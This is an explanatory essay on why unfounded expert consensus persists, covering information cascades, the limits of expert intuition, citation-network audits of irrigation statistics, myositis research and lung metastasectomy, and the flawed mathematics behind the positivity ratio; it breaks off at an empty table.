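# Unfounded expert consensus: why it persists and how outside critics detect it

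## When agreement among experts is evidence, and when it is not

An expert consensus is agreement on a claim among most of the people whom a field recognises as competent to judge it. Patients, courts and governments constantly rely on such agreement because nobody can check more than a small part of what they need to know. Philosophers call this deference, which means adopting the experts' view because it is theirs, without judging the evidence oneself. Deference usually serves people well, but occasionally a field agrees for years on a claim that sounds rigorous but has little or no evidence behind it. Such agreement is an unfounded consensus. The people who expose it are sometimes outside critics, who challenge the claim without belonging to the group whose standing, income or training depends on it.

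In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, the philosopher Miriam Solomon makes a modest case for deferring to experts. She writes that experts are more likely than non-experts to be right, and that their agreement can be additional evidence, though consensus is not certainty. How much evidence it adds depends on how the experts came to agree.

### Many people judging separately

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave the first mathematical treatment of the question in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a family of theorems about group decisions, of which his is the earliest. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that each member is competent, meaning right more often than wrong, and that the members judge independently, so that one member's mistake does not make another's more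 likely.

Suppose that each judge errs in 30% of cases, independently of the others. A majority of three errs only if at least two of them err, which happens in 21.6% of cases. With eleven judges the figure is 7.8%, and with 101 it is about 1.3 in 100,000, because at least 51 people would have to make the same mistake. The majority is more accurate than any single judge only because the judges tend to err on different cases, so those who are right usually outvote those who are wrong.

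Real groups seldom meet the second premise, independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker theorem that does not require it, in which large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones. Independence can fail even if no expert copies another, because experts often learn from the same textbooks and use the same instruments. Adding experts cancels individual errors but not shared ones. If a faulty instrument misleads a whole field on one question in twenty, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many experts the field has.

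Experts can still judge independently when they discuss their work with each other. An expert who changes her mind after checking a colleague's argument has used her own competence. If she changes it merely because the colleague did, she has not, and the group has one fewer judgement than it appears to have. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, therefore defends the old ideal of judging for oneself as it applies to people who serve as experts, while accepting that inquiry is social.

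### When each person can see the earlier verdicts

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modeled people deciding one after another whether to adopt or reject something. In the simplest version, adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way with some fixed probability, and sees all the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. Each person wants only to be right and gains nothing by conforming.

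As with the jury, each person's private evidence is right 70% of the time. In the original model, a person tosses a coin when their private evidence and the evidence from others balance exactly. Here that person follows their private evidence instead, which simplifies the arithmetic and makes the group more likely to be right.

The first person has only their own evidence and follows it, so everyone later in the line can infer what it was. If the second person's evidence agrees with the first verdict, they give the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel because they are equally strong, and the second person follows their own under the tie rule. Either way, everyone later in the line can infer the second person's evidence too.

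If the first two people gave opposite verdicts, the verdicts cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. If the first two agreed, the third person knows of two pieces of evidence on one side and has at most one on the other, so the sensible choice is to agree with them, whatever the third person's own evidence shows.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds in favour of a side by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, for each piece of evidence supporting it.

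| Lead of one side so far | Chance that the leading side is right | Same chance once the next person holds contrary evidence | That person's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No side leads | Not applicable | Follows own evidence |
| One | 70% | 50% | Follows own evidence (tie) |
| Two | 84.5% | 70% | Copies the leading side |

Once one verdict leads by two, the third person will give it regardless of their own evidence. The fourth person can see this, so they learn nothing from the third's verdict and make the same choice. So does everyone after them. In this pattern, called an information cascade, each person copies those before them and disregards their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information.

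We can calculate the chance that the whole line goes wrong by taking people in pairs. Both members of a pair hold correct evidence with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which starts a correct cascade, and both hold misleading evidence with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which starts a wrong one. In the remaining 0.42 of cases they disagree, their verdicts cancel, and the next pair starts afresh. The probability W of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore W = 0.09 + 0.42W, which gives W = 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%.

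The 101 independent judges had evidence of the same quality, and as a group they were wrong about 1.3 times in 100,000. Letting them hear one another's verdicts in turn makes error about 12,000 times more likely. The group does even worse with the coin toss of the original model. The formula derived by Bikhchandani and his co-authors gives a 24.7% chance of a wrong cascade, not much better than the 30% chance of error for a person who ignores everybody else.

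A headcount doesn't show how many experts judged independently. Suppose each expert, judging alone, has a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If ten judge separately and all agree, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. If only the first two judge separately and the other eight copy them, the odds are a little over 5 to 1, and another thousand copiers would not change them.

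### How far the model carries over

Cascades can go wrong because people pass on their verdicts without the evidence for them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares the cascade with an arrangement in which each person also sees the evidence that earlier people held. In that arrangement, the shared evidence keeps growing, and the group eventually settles on the right answer. By the same logic, a field whose members read one another's data is less likely to settle on a wrong answer than one whose members read only one another's conclusions.

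Prestige makes this problem worse. Suppose that the first speaker is right 71% of the time, everyone else is right 70% of the time, and everyone knows these rates. A second person whose evidence points the other way has reason to defer to the first, and so does everyone after that. The group is then wrong 29% of the time, as often as the first speaker alone. Bikhchandani and his colleagues note that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which limits this effect.

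The model is a simplification, and its result is severe partly because it allows only two verdicts. The same survey analyzes a version in which the truth is either 0 or 1 but people can also choose positions in between. When evidence is right 70% of the time, increasing the number of available positions from three to five cuts the typical error of the final cascade from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if the evidence is right only 51% of the time, having 49 positions is no better than having three. If people occasionally have nearly conclusive evidence, the group eventually reaches the truth, though this may take a very long time. The 15.5% figure is therefore a result of the model and not an estimate for any actual field, though the direction of the effect carries over.

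Tonsillectomy is a plausible example from medicine. For decades surgeons more or less routinely removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support the practice. In England in 1938, the rate was half the national average in some regions and three times the average in others, and the only factor investigators could implicate was local medical opinion. The economists proposed this in 1992 as a likely cascade. The pattern fits, but local training habits would produce much the same regional differences, and the economists say that real cases usually mix several causes.

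The model predicts that a cascade will break easily, because it rests on the evidence of about two people. If someone publishes a single contrary finding, no stronger than one person's private evidence, the lead falls from two to one, and the next person whose own evidence is contrary will again follow their own evidence. This prediction fits long-lived errors badly, since some unfounded consensuses have lasted for decades despite published criticism. In their original paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast copying with other sources of uniformity, including penalties for deviants, practical advantages in doing what others do, and a preference for conformity. These make agreement firmer the longer it lasts. So where a consensus has survived good contrary evidence, copying is unlikely to be the full explanation.

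### Feedback

Even experts who judge separately need some way of finding out when they are wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuitive judgement deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on the errors of intuition and Klein on its successes, but they found that they largely agreed. They concluded that skilled judgement needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

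Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because sick infants show early signs and a nurse soon learns whether her suspicion was right. Researchers found that some of these nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not explain how at first, but careful interviews about particular cases revealed a set of cues. Some of the cues were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

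Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied highly educated, experienced specialists and found that their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that the specialists failed because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to foresee, and because feedback on long-term forecasts is late, sparse and ambiguous.

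Whether someone is an expert depends on the task as well as the profession. In a 1992 review on which the two psychologists draw, James Shanteau listed livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts among the occupations with real expertise, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts among those whose experienced members performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be reliable on accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that researchers have agreed since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under conditions one can specify.

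Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Such experience produces confidence without skill, and that confidence feels the same as confidence based on skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had next to no predictive value, yet he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate.

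Kahneman and Klein were writing about the intuitions of individuals, so applying their argument to whole fields requires one adjustment. When daily work provides no feedback, a field can create it by running controlled trials or blind tests and by repeating earlier studies. If it does not, its members may practise for decades without discovering their errors. A numerical example in the 1992 cascade paper shows that even a little public evidence makes a correct cascade more likely. With private evidence that is right 75% of the time, the thousandth person in the line is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. One public release of new evidence per thousand people, on average, raises this to 0.86, and ten releases raise it to 0.98.

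The philosopher Moti Mizrahi takes a much harsher view in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. He argues that nobody has justified treating an expert's judgement as evidence at all, since experiments often find that experts do no better than novices, or than chance, and share much the same biases. Irrelevant starting figures sway judges, physicians respond to whether a treatment is framed as a gain or a loss, and professional philosophers judge moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they see them. These findings are a reason for caution, but they don't establish his conclusion. Much of the work concerns forecasting and diagnosis under uncertainty, where Kahneman and Klein would also expect experts to struggle, and it does not apply to the neonatal nurses. Experts can share a bias with novices and still be right far more often. Mizrahi's evidence does cast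 doubt on the independence of experts' judgements, since a bias that pushes everyone in a field the same way will not cancel out in a majority.

### Unfounded, false and dishonest

An unfounded claim is one that the available evidence does not support, but it may still be true. In the worked example, about 84.5% of cascades settle on the right answer, even though the agreement of a thousand people rests on the evidence of two. In a historical case, early medical reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol set off a fad. A later study contradicted the reports and ended the fad, but a further study suggested that oat bran was moderately effective after all. People who had rushed to buy it on the first reports turned out to be roughly right, though they had little evidence for their belief.

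A claim isn't unfounded just because most believers have never checked it. Very few people have examined the evidence that the earth is round, but the evidence exists and anyone who doubts it can look. A consensus becomes suspect when a doubter looks for the evidence and finds only other people who agree. To show that a consensus is unfounded, a critic only has to show that the supporting evidence is missing or defective. To show that the claim is false, the critic needs evidence against it, which is harder to get. It is easy to mistake showing that a claim is unfounded for showing that it is false.

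Showing that a consensus is unfounded does not prove that anyone lied. Fraud requires someone to invent data or assert what they know to be untrue. In a cascade, everyone reasons correctly from what they can see and reports their verdict honestly, and the group may still be wrong. A wide range of cases falls between the two, in which people sincerely believe what it suits them to believe, or a company pays for some studies and not for others. Solomon notes that trust in experts depends on their integrity as well as their knowledge, and mentions public concern about biased research by drug companies. The causes in well-documented cases span this range: copying (irrigation's share of food and water), borrowed technicality (the positivity ratio in psychology), weak statistics (genes for depression), commercial capture (opioids and addiction), professional bias (bite-mark matching) and ideological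 commitment (teaching children to guess words from context).

Critics can be outsiders to different degrees. A statistician who examines a psychological theory is an outsider to that theory but not to research. A dissenting member of a profession knows its methods and may have a career to lose. A journalist or a patient has less at stake professionally and usually less training too. Critics who are further from the group escape some of the pressures that hold a consensus together, but they often lack some of the knowledge needed to judge it.

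In the cascade model, a critic outside the cascade whose contrary evidence is no better or worse than anyone else's will be wrong 70% of the time, as the last row of the table implies. The group still gains if the critic speaks up, because everyone who comes later can use evidence that would have stayed private. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a version in which a few people overrate their own evidence and so follow it when others would copy. These people are no better informed than the rest, but their choices can improve the decisions of those who come later.

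## Claims that spread by citation: irrigation's share of food and water

In the cascade model, people see earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Published research should be less vulnerable to cascades, because authors name their sources and any reader can trace a claim back to the data. But this only helps if someone does the tracing, and for about fifty years hardly anyone traced two well-known figures about farming.

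Irrigated agriculture is said to produce 40% of the world's crops and use 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Researchers usually cite one or both figures in the opening lines of a paper to show why their subject matters. The World Bank also cites irrigation's large share of water when it argues that some of that water will have to go to cities and industry, and a widely used model of the land surface uses the 70% figure as an input.

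### Following the references

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, investigated where the numbers came from. They searched a full-text database for documents in which words such as "irrigation", "water", "global" and "70" appeared close together, and checked each result for the claim. They then looked up every source cited for it, and the sources of those sources, until they could trace the claim no further. This produced 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024, 768 on food and 2,925 on water.

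In citation network analysis, each document is a node, and each citation made to support the claim is an arrow (an "edge") from the citing document to the cited one. A citation path is any unbroken sequence of arrows. If paper A cites B for the claim and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. A document with no outgoing arrows is an endpoint. If the claim is well supported, the endpoints should contain data.

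About 30% of the documents in each network were endpoints, which gives the impression of hundreds of independent confirmations. Only about 1.5% of those endpoints, or roughly 17 of the 3,693 documents, contained original data.

Many paths ended in documents that did not contain the number. Researchers call such a citation a dead end. For example, at least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report on water and energy for the 40% figure, but the report does not contain it. Dead ends accounted for about 40% of paths in the food network and 30% in the water network. Another 40% and 30%, respectively, led to documents that contained the number but gave neither data nor a source. Puy and colleagues conclude that, in total, about 80% of the food paths and 60% of the water paths lead to no evidence. They could not obtain the documents at the end of a further 11%.

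These percentages are less exact than they look. The paper's formula gives the share of documents with at least one path to a bad endpoint. A document with one path to a dead end and another to good data still counts towards the dead ends. It can also count twice, once for a dead end and once for an unsourced claim. The formula leaves out documents that are themselves endpoints, and only about 70% remain, so the food total must include some double counting if the team applied the formula as printed. The scarcity of original data doesn't depend on this calculation and is the stronger finding.

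Dead ends in citation trails probably come from an ordinary habit. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* describes how an author learns of an original work from a later paper, then cites only the original, perhaps without reading it. If the later paper misreported the original, the error spreads and the reference list doesn't show where it came from.

### Amplification and hardening

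Amplification is the spread of a claim through papers that cite it but add no data on it. The most extreme case in the water network is a document that supported the 70% figure with 23 citations, which look like strong support to a reader. Eight of them were dead ends, and two led to unsourced statements. None of the 39 citation paths that started from the document reached original data.

The ten most cited documents in each network received about a fifth of all direct citations. Of these, only Aquastat and Faostat, two databases run by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), contained relevant data.

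Numbers also changed as authors passed them on. One document gives irrigation's share of food production as 40% and cites a source that gives 40–45%. Others turn "approximately 70%" into 70%, or "up to 40%" into 40%. These documents present a hedged figure as fact without new evidence, which Puy and colleagues call transmutation. It occurred in 9% of citation paths. In about 8% of paths, authors instead added a hedge that their source lacked. Since the two rates are nearly equal, careless copying explains the pattern better than a general push towards certainty.

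Some changes affected the meaning, as when several authors confused withdrawing water with consuming it. A farmer who withdraws water from a river may return much of it through drainage, and people downstream can use it again. Water that evaporates from a field or passes through a crop is lost to them. A region may therefore have water to spare if irrigation accounts for 70% of withdrawals, but probably not if irrigation consumes 70% of the available water.

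Even the University of Birmingham's announcement of the study, *Widely cited stat on global water and food security ‘hearsay’*, altered the result slightly. It says that only 1.5% of the documents "citing" the statistics contain original data. In the paper, the 1.5% refers to documents that other authors cited as support, a much smaller group.

### What the data support

The oldest original source for the food figure in the network is a book by the Soviet hydrologist L'vovich, published in English in 1979. L'vovich calculated that irrigated land would have to provide 40% of all grain by 2000. This was a projection, and it covered only grain. The oldest source in the network with data on water is a 1992 report by the World Resources Institute, which used national statistics from France, the United States and the Soviet Union. Each of these two sources has only one citation in the network.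 Puy and colleagues also found works from between 1974 and 1990 that had calculated a water figure close to 70% from water use in each sector, but nobody in the network had cited them.

Most authors who wanted a strong authority cited Aquastat. From 1995 onward, its data on irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, about a quarter of the world's total, and none are in Europe or the Americas. Nearly all the values are carried over from earlier years or filled in by a similar rule. The 40% figure matches the simple average across these countries, which counts a small country as much as a large one.

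The water data are better. The familiar 70% matches the average across countries when each is weighted by the water it withdraws, though the simple average is far off. Puy and colleagues treat this as a limit on what the number can mean. The objection is weak, because irrigation's share of all the water withdrawn in the world is the weighted average.

The team then recalculated both figures. For food, the share of grain from irrigated land is the irrigated harvest divided by the total harvest, and each harvest is area multiplied by yield. The greatest uncertainty is the area of rain-fed land, since published estimates range from 700 million to 1,600 million hectares. Suppose 350 million hectares of irrigated land yield 4.5 tonnes of wheat per hectare and rain-fed land yields 3.5 tonnes, all values near the middle of the published ranges. Irrigation then produces 39% of the wheat with the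 low estimate of rain-fed land and 22% with the high estimate.

Puy and colleagues repeated such calculations many times, drawing each input from the spread of available estimates. They did the same for water, using withdrawals by irrigation, industry and households in 140 countries.

| | Food (wheat and maize) | Fresh water withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar figure | 40% | 70% |
| Full range of simulations | 18–50% | 45–90% |
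| Middle 95% of simulations | 23–44% | 70–85% |
| Simulations below the familiar figure | About 80% | About 2.5% |

The water figure is therefore roughly plausible and, if anything, a little low. The food figure is probably too high, at least for wheat and maize, the only crops in the calculation. The literature that repeated these figures did not establish either of them.

The uncertainty is wider than the table suggests. Puy and colleagues point out that the water models all rely on the same map of irrigated land, although at least four others exist. Their own method also understates the uncertainty because it draws a value for each country separately. An overestimate for one country then tends to offset an underestimate for another. But a model that overstates irrigation in India may well overstate it in Pakistan too, in which case the errors don't cancel.

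Even so, the team gives the extremes too much weight. It describes four policy situations by combining the highest and lowest values, and treats all four as consistent with the data. Two of them assume that irrigation takes only about 45% of fresh water, but about 97.5% of the team's own simulations gave 70% or more.

The number remains in official use. FAO's page *Agricultural water management*, updated in June 2026, puts agriculture's share of freshwater withdrawals at 72%, with no source beside the figure. The page links further down to Aquastat, FAO's own database, but readers have to look for the data themselves.

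### Where the method came from

The neurologist Steven Greenberg had developed this kind of map to study a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists held that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) collected all 242 English-language papers on the belief in the main medical database. He found 675 citations among them and 220,553 citation paths supporting the belief.

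The number of paths is huge partly because a single citation can add many of them. When a new paper cites a review from which a thousand paths already start, it adds 1,001 more, one that ends at the review and one that continues along each of the thousand. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold. The number of paths measures how densely authors cited one another, and is a poor measure of how many people had examined any muscle.

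Greenberg compared four papers whose data supported the belief, all from one laboratory, with six whose data weakened or refuted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Another two of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers and showed that some of the suspect molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in other diseases.

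The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, although nobody had published a rebuttal of the contrary data. Greenberg calls this citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers whose content conflicts with a claim. To see how much the neglect mattered, he simulated a network in which every author who cited the supportive evidence also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers ranked among the authorities in the field.

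This helps explain how a cascade can last for years even though the cascade model predicts that a single contrary finding can break it. The finding can do so only if people see it. In the myositis literature, 95% of all citation paths ran through four reviews by one research group, and none of the reviews mentioned the contrary data. Greenberg suggests that many authors did not know about those data.

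Citation bias doesn't require dishonesty. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop recalls that in talks on the genetics of children's language problems, she regularly cited three twin studies that agreed with one another. For a year or two she left out a fourth with very different results, although she knew it well and had collaborated with its authors. She noticed the omission only when she was writing a review.

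The bias in the myositis papers also affected funding. Greenberg used the US Freedom of Information Act to request 27 grant applications funded by the National Institutes of Health, and received nine. Eight contained citation bias or facts "invented" by citation, such as a hypothesis cited as an established result. Of their 23 citations to original data, only one acknowledged evidence against the belief. The nine seem to have been those most relevant to the claim, so they may not represent the rest.

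Greenberg did no experiments on whether β amyloid harms muscle, and says so. Later evidence has weakened that belief. The Monarch Initiative's disease database entry, *Inclusion Body Myositis*, says that positive results still come almost entirely from the original laboratory, and that a broad survey of the proteins in damaged fibres reported no enrichment of β amyloid. The more modest claim that β amyloid is one of several proteins that form clumps in the muscle still stands. The entry also lists Greenberg's map among the reasons for doubt. The map is a fair reason to discount the earlier agreement, but it contains no evidence about muscle.

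### A belief mapped and then tested

Researchers in London later applied the method to an operation, and then tested the operation itself. When colorectal cancer spreads to the lungs, surgeons often remove the secondary tumours because they believe almost no patient would otherwise live another five years. Tom Treasure, a surgeon who was receiving more and more referrals for this operation, could find no good evidence that it lengthened life.

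Fiorentino, Vasilakis and Treasure (2011), in *Clinical reports of pulmonary metastasectomy for colorectal cancer*, examined the references in 51 reports covering 3,504 patients. None of the reports showed how similar patients fared without surgery. Fourteen cited a 1944 lecture in which Alfred Blalock used the removal of an entire lung, which happened to contain a secondary tumour, as evidence that a patient could survive such surgery. He did not report whether it controlled the cancer. Only two of the 51 reports cited the Swedish surgeon Torkel Åberg, who had pointed out in 1980 that people assumed nobody survived five years without the operation but had no comparison group to prove it.

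The assumption had reached official guidance. In 2004 the body that advises the health service in England stated that surgery for tumours in the liver or lung could raise five-year survival for some patients from "close to zero to over 30%". The only reference for this claim was a study of liver surgery, which contained no information on the lungs.

Surgeons had nonetheless seen many of their patients live for years. Treasure (2014), in *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, explains how this could happen even if the operation did nothing. Only 2–3% of patients whose cancer has spread to the lungs have the operation, and doctors choose those with few tumours and slow disease. If, for example, 50 of 1,000 patients would live five years with or without surgery, and doctors operate on 100 patients including those 50, half of the operated patients will be alive after five years and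 people will credit the surgeon.

Treasure and his colleagues began PulMiCC, a trial that randomly assigned patients to surgery or to monitoring alone. Milosevic, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Pulmonary Metastasectomy in Colorectal Cancer*, give the results for all 93 patients. Estimated five-year survival was 36.4% with surgery and 29.6% without, but median survival was slightly shorter with surgery, at 3.5 years compared with 3.8. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of the two groups, was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.56. The data are therefore compatible with surgery reducing the death rate by 44% or increasing it by 56%.

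The trial's confidence interval for survival without surgery was 15% to 46%, so the old assumption of nearly zero is false. In *Reply to ‘Comment on “The myth of pulmonary metastasectomy’*, Macbeth and Fallowfield (2020) call it highly improbable that the true figure is below 5%. It is still unknown whether the operation gives some smaller benefit. Belief in that benefit is unfounded, but the trial did not disprove it.

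The main obstacle was recruitment. The organisers had planned to randomise 300 patients but closed the trial early. In the trial's first report, *Pulmonary Metastasectomy versus Continued Active Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer (PulMiCC)*, the investigators looked at 155 patients who had not entered the randomised part and found that at least 56% were left out because of clinicians' decisions. Doctors who are sure that an operation saves lives will hesitate to leave it to chance, so the consensus made the operation harder to test. Yet Milosevic and colleagues calculate that if surgery raised five-year survival from 5% to 40%, as these doctors believed, a trial of only 40 patients would have had an 83% chance of detecting the benefit.

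*Controlled Trial Data Casts Doubt on the Supposed Benefit of Lung Metastasectomy* (Macbeth and Treasure, 2022) describes 263 patients outside the randomised groups for whom doctors chose surgery and 128 for whom they chose against it. Those chosen for surgery lived significantly longer. There was no such difference among the randomised patients, as one would expect if selection produced most of the apparent benefit.

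Professional opinion has partly shifted. A 2017 editorial in a European surgical journal called this kind of surgery "a pillar of modern thoracic surgery". In 2023, *Metastasectomy for colorectal pulmonary metastases*, by van Dorp, Gonzalez and colleagues, introduced a survey of European chest surgeons by describing the operation as debated and without a consensus. English guidance in 2020 still advised doctors to consider it.

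### What an outsider needs, and what a map leaves out

Much of this checking takes more patience than expertise. Anyone who can open a report and search it for "40%" can identify a dead end. Getting the documents is harder. Puy and eight colleagues could not obtain some of those they needed, and Greenberg received only a third of the grant applications he asked for.

Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, shows how much someone from another discipline can detect. Leng, who works in science and technology studies, examined how reviews from 1969 to 1984 used four trials of fat-controlled diets for people with heart disease. Only one trial's investigators thought their results favoured the diet, and 23 of the 28 reviews that supported the diet cited only that trial. Because Leng classified the trials by their investigators' conclusions, he did not have to judge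 the cardiology himself. But choosing which trials to compare took some knowledge of medical research, and a critic could dispute his decision to leave out several well-known ones because of their design.

The method does not always find bias. In *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017) mapped citations in 36 articles on whether indoor pools cause asthma in children. Researchers were more likely to cite large studies, studies with data and their own earlier work. They also cited articles that confirmed the link somewhat more often than others, but this result was not robust. Duyx and colleagues counted the citations researchers could have made as well as those they made, which is a fairer test than counting actual citations alone.

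No comparable standard exists for dead ends. Judging how alarming it is that 60% of paths lead nowhere would require the same percentage for a range of claims known to be sound, and none of these studies provides it. Scientists often cite carelessly for true claims, especially in the first lines of a paper. The percentage therefore reveals little about whether a claim is true. In the irrigation study, 60% of the water figure's paths led to no evidence, yet the figure turned out to be about right. The map showed that authors had not supported the number, but checking its accuracy took a separate calculation from the data.

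A citation map can also miss evidence that nobody in the network cited, such as the early calculations of water use. Somebody who knows the subject is more likely to find it. Greenberg was a neurologist writing about a muscle disease, and Treasure was a surgeon who had been asked to perform the operation he doubted. Puy had spent years studying irrigation models and had argued that they hide uncertainty about how efficiently farmers use water (Puy, 2022). All three knew enough to notice what was missing, and all three already had a view on the question. Puy had used a related figure himself. *Are the results of the groundwater model robust?* (Puy, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2019), a letter criticising a model of the world's groundwater, put irrigation's share of all the groundwater pumped worldwide at about 70%.

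## Mathematics that nobody in the field checked: the positivity ratio

Anyone can search a report for "40%", but in many fields few people know enough mathematics to check a mathematical argument. A faulty derivation can therefore pass from paper to paper even if every citation is accurate. This happened in positive psychology, a field the psychologist Martin Seligman launched in 1998 to study happiness, resilience and other desirable states of mind.

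In 2005 the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the management consultant Marcial Losada published a paper in *American Psychologist*, the main journal of the American Psychological Association. They claimed that people flourish only if their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish outside that range. They said the same limits held for individuals, couples and groups of any size.

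Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, counted 322 scholarly citations of the positivity ratio paper by April 2013. Fredrickson gave the ratio a chapter in her popular book *Positivity* (2009), and the paperback's subtitle included "the 3-to-1 Ratio That Will Change Your Life". Seligman also promoted the ratio. *Can This Marriage Be Saved?*, an article in the trade magazine Chief Learning Officer, told managers that the ratio predicts whether business teams succeed. According to The Week's *This is what happens when you blow a celebrated theory wide open*, Fredrickson also cited the paper in a 2011 journal issue devoted to a $125 million US Army programme for soldiers' mental fitness.

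Senior people in positive psychology presented the exact figure in lectures as a finding, and for almost eight years nobody refuted it in a psychology journal. Citation counts don't show how many psychologists believed it, though.

### Equations for a heated fluid

In the 1990s Losada ran a laboratory at EDS, an American computer services company, where observers behind one-way mirrors watched meetings of 60 business teams, each with eight members. The observers coded remarks as positive or negative, as inquiry or advocacy, and as focused on the speaker's side or on others. Losada also counted each team's "nexi", which seem to have been the pairs of members whose behaviour was correlated throughout the meeting. High-performing teams averaged 32 nexi, medium ones 22 and low ones 18.

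In a 1999 paper Losada claimed that the emotions in these meetings followed the Lorenz equations, a set of differential equations from the physics of fluids. A differential equation describes how fast something changes at each moment. With continuous interest, for example, a bank balance grows at a rate equal to the interest rate times the current balance. Anyone who knows this rule and the opening balance can calculate the balance at any later time.

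Edward Lorenz published his equations in 1963 as a deliberately simplified model of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below. Three quantities, X, Y and Z, describe the fluid's motion and the temperature differences within it:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

The left side of each line is the rate of change of one quantity. The constants σ and b describe properties of the fluid and its flow, and r measures roughly how strongly the heating drives the fluid to circulate. If r is below 1, the fluid comes to rest. With somewhat more heating it can circulate steadily. Steady circulation becomes unstable when r passes a critical value:

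r = σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1)

Beyond this value the motion is typically chaotic, meaning that it looks random although the equations contain no randomness, and that a tiny difference at the start soon leads to a completely different path. A plot of the chaotic motion looks like a butterfly.

Lorenz used σ = 10 and b = 8/3, which give a critical value of 24.7368. He took both constants from the geophysicist Saltzman, who chose them in 1962 as a convenient illustration. A wide range of other values give much the same behaviour.

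### From the fluid to 2.9013

The derivation of the ratio spans three papers. In the first, Losada set r, a quantity that measures heating, equal to a team's number of nexi, or correlated pairs. He gave no reason why the two should be equal.

In the second, Losada and Emily Heaphy (2004) connected r to emotions. Each wing of the butterfly has an empty centre, which lies at Z = r − 1. They called Z "emotional space", subtracted 16 from its value at the centre, and multiplied the result by 0.375, which is 1/b. This gave a formula for the ratio of positive to negative remarks:

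ratio = (r − 1 − 16) × 0.375

The number 16 was their simulation's starting value. As Brown and colleagues point out, this value has no effect on where the butterfly lies, so it should not appear in a formula for its centre.

At most one of the formula's three close matches with the observations could count as a test. The formula gives 5.625 for high-performing teams (the recordings gave 5.614), 1.875 for medium teams (1.855) and 0.375 for low-performing teams (0.363). But it is a straight line, and anyone free to choose its slope and height can make it pass through two points exactly. Brown and colleagues suspect that Losada and Heaphy chose the subtraction and the multiplication afterwards to fit the data.

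Fredrickson and Losada completed the derivation in 2005. They identified flourishing with chaos and put the critical value of r into the formula:

(24.7368 − 1 − 16) × 0.375 = 2.9013

The result depends entirely on the constants. If Saltzman had chosen σ = 16, the butterfly would have looked much the same, but the critical value of r would have been 28.108 and the minimum ratio for flourishing would have been 4.1655. Brown and colleagues remark that he might well have chosen 16 if humans counted in base 16. Similarly, if Losada and Heaphy had started their simulation at 10 instead of 16, the same formula would have given a minimum ratio of about 5.15.

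The upper limit has another fault. A ratio of 11.6346 corresponds to an r of about 48.03. Chaotic and regular behaviour alternate in an intricate pattern until r reaches at least 200, but Fredrickson and Losada apparently believed that chaos ends at 48.03.

The claim that the ratio applies to groups of any size also contradicts the model. Brown and colleagues infer that Losada counted a pair twice if each member's behaviour was linked to the other's, so a team of eight could have up to 8 × 7 = 56 nexi. If so, a team of five could have at most 20 and a couple at most two. Both numbers are below the critical value, so according to the model neither group could ever flourish.

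### What a valid model would have needed

Brown and colleagues list five conditions that anyone applying differential equations to people, or to anything else, has to meet first.

| Condition | What Losada offered in 1999 |
|---|---|
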